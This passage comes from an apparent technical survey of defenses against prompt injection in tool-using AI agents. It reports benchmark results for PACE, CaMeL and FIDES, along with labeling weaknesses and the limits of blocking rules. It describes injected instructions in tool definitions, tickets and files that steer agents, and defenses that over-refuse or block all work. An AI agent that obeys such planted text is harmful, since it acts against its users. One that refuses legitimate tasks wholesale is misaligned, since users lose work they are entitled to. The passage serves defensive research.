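*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system and tests it on MCPTox and MSB, another MCP benchmark. Before each call, the system traces where the inputs came from and checks whether the user's request authorized the call's effects. It treats text from a tool definition as untrusted, just like text from a ticket.

On MCPTox, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 86.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna without a defense and 2.7% with PACE. PACE barely changed the model's refusal rate, which went from 28.0% to 28.6%. A simple allowlist reduced the attack success rate to 16.3% but raised the refusal rate to 55.8%. On MSB, PACE reduced the attack success rate from 98.8% to 3.8%.

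Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. The attack rates for GPT-5.6 Luna again refer to the most effective group:

| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0% | 73.6% |

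CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little, because the agent completed nothing. Its 36.1% on AgentDojo is surprisingly high for a design meant to block such attacks by construction, and may reflect the policies used in this test. Results for FIDES also conflict. Li and colleagues report that up to 40.5% of attacks got past it on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, while Kolluri and colleagues report that it performed similarly to Prudentia, which blocked every attack there. A defense's performance evidently depends on who configures it, so PACE's lead over its rivals is less certain than its improvement over no defense.

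A further experiment tested PACE's parts separately, using Qwen-3.8-27B on some of the AgentDojo cases. Data tracking alone stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. Checking each call against the user's request also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. This suggests a company should first write good call-time rules, then add tracking for the cases those rules miss.

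In a small test with attacks that adapted to PACE, none of 30 attempts succeeded, compared with 21 without a defense. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. The version in these tests also sometimes restores a call that its tracking would block, so PACE's formal guarantee about data flows doesn't cover every call.

### Getting the labels right

All these defenses depend on correct labels, and MCP provides very little information for creating them. Metere points out that the protocol has no field for how sensitive the data sent to a server may be. An untrusted server's annotations can't substitute for this field.

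A single label per tool is often too crude. The mail `search` tool can return a colleague's note and a stranger's message in the same result. Labeling all mail untrusted would restrict almost every session, while labeling it all trusted would include any email an attacker sends. Costa and colleagues suggest labeling each field separately and inferring a message's readers from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared the message more widely.

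Missing labels are dangerous too. Microsoft's framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting to label `read_ticket` would turn off the protection without any warning. PACE refuses calls to tools that have no description of their effects, which is safer, but someone has to describe every tool.

Labels can also get lost when the model copies text. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) examines a system that checks labels only when one tool's output passes directly to another tool. If the model reads the output and copies it into an ordinary input, the copy carries no label. The system can prevent this by giving the model a reference to sensitive text instead of the text itself.

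A tool that secretly carries data over from one call to another, as the signed text-extraction tool did with the salary sheet, is harder to handle. CaMeL and FIDES label a reply mainly by the tool's identity and the current call's inputs, so they can mislabel a reply that contains data from an earlier call. Aun and colleagues found a case in which CaMeL labeled such a reply public.

### Tasks that need all three conditions

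The main objection to these rules is that they exclude much of what people want agents to do. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the three conditions restrict the use of agents. Answering a customer can require all three, because the agent has to read the customer's message, look up private records and send a reply.

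AgentDojo gives a rough idea of how often tracking interferes with an agent's work. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depend on data the agent reads along the way in 5% of its office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 42.9% of its Slack tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An attacker who adds text to that file would request the same kind of action, so a rule based only on the file's origin must either block both the legitimate and the malicious instructions or allow both.

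The objection is therefore right about agents that act without supervision on instructions in outsiders' text, but it is much weaker for an agent that uses such text only as information. The support agent can read a ticket and reply to its author under the reader rule, and a person can approve the few replies that draw on other customers' mail. `create_draft` is the safer choice while employees have time to review each reply. If the company later adds `send_message`, it should have the reader rule in place first.
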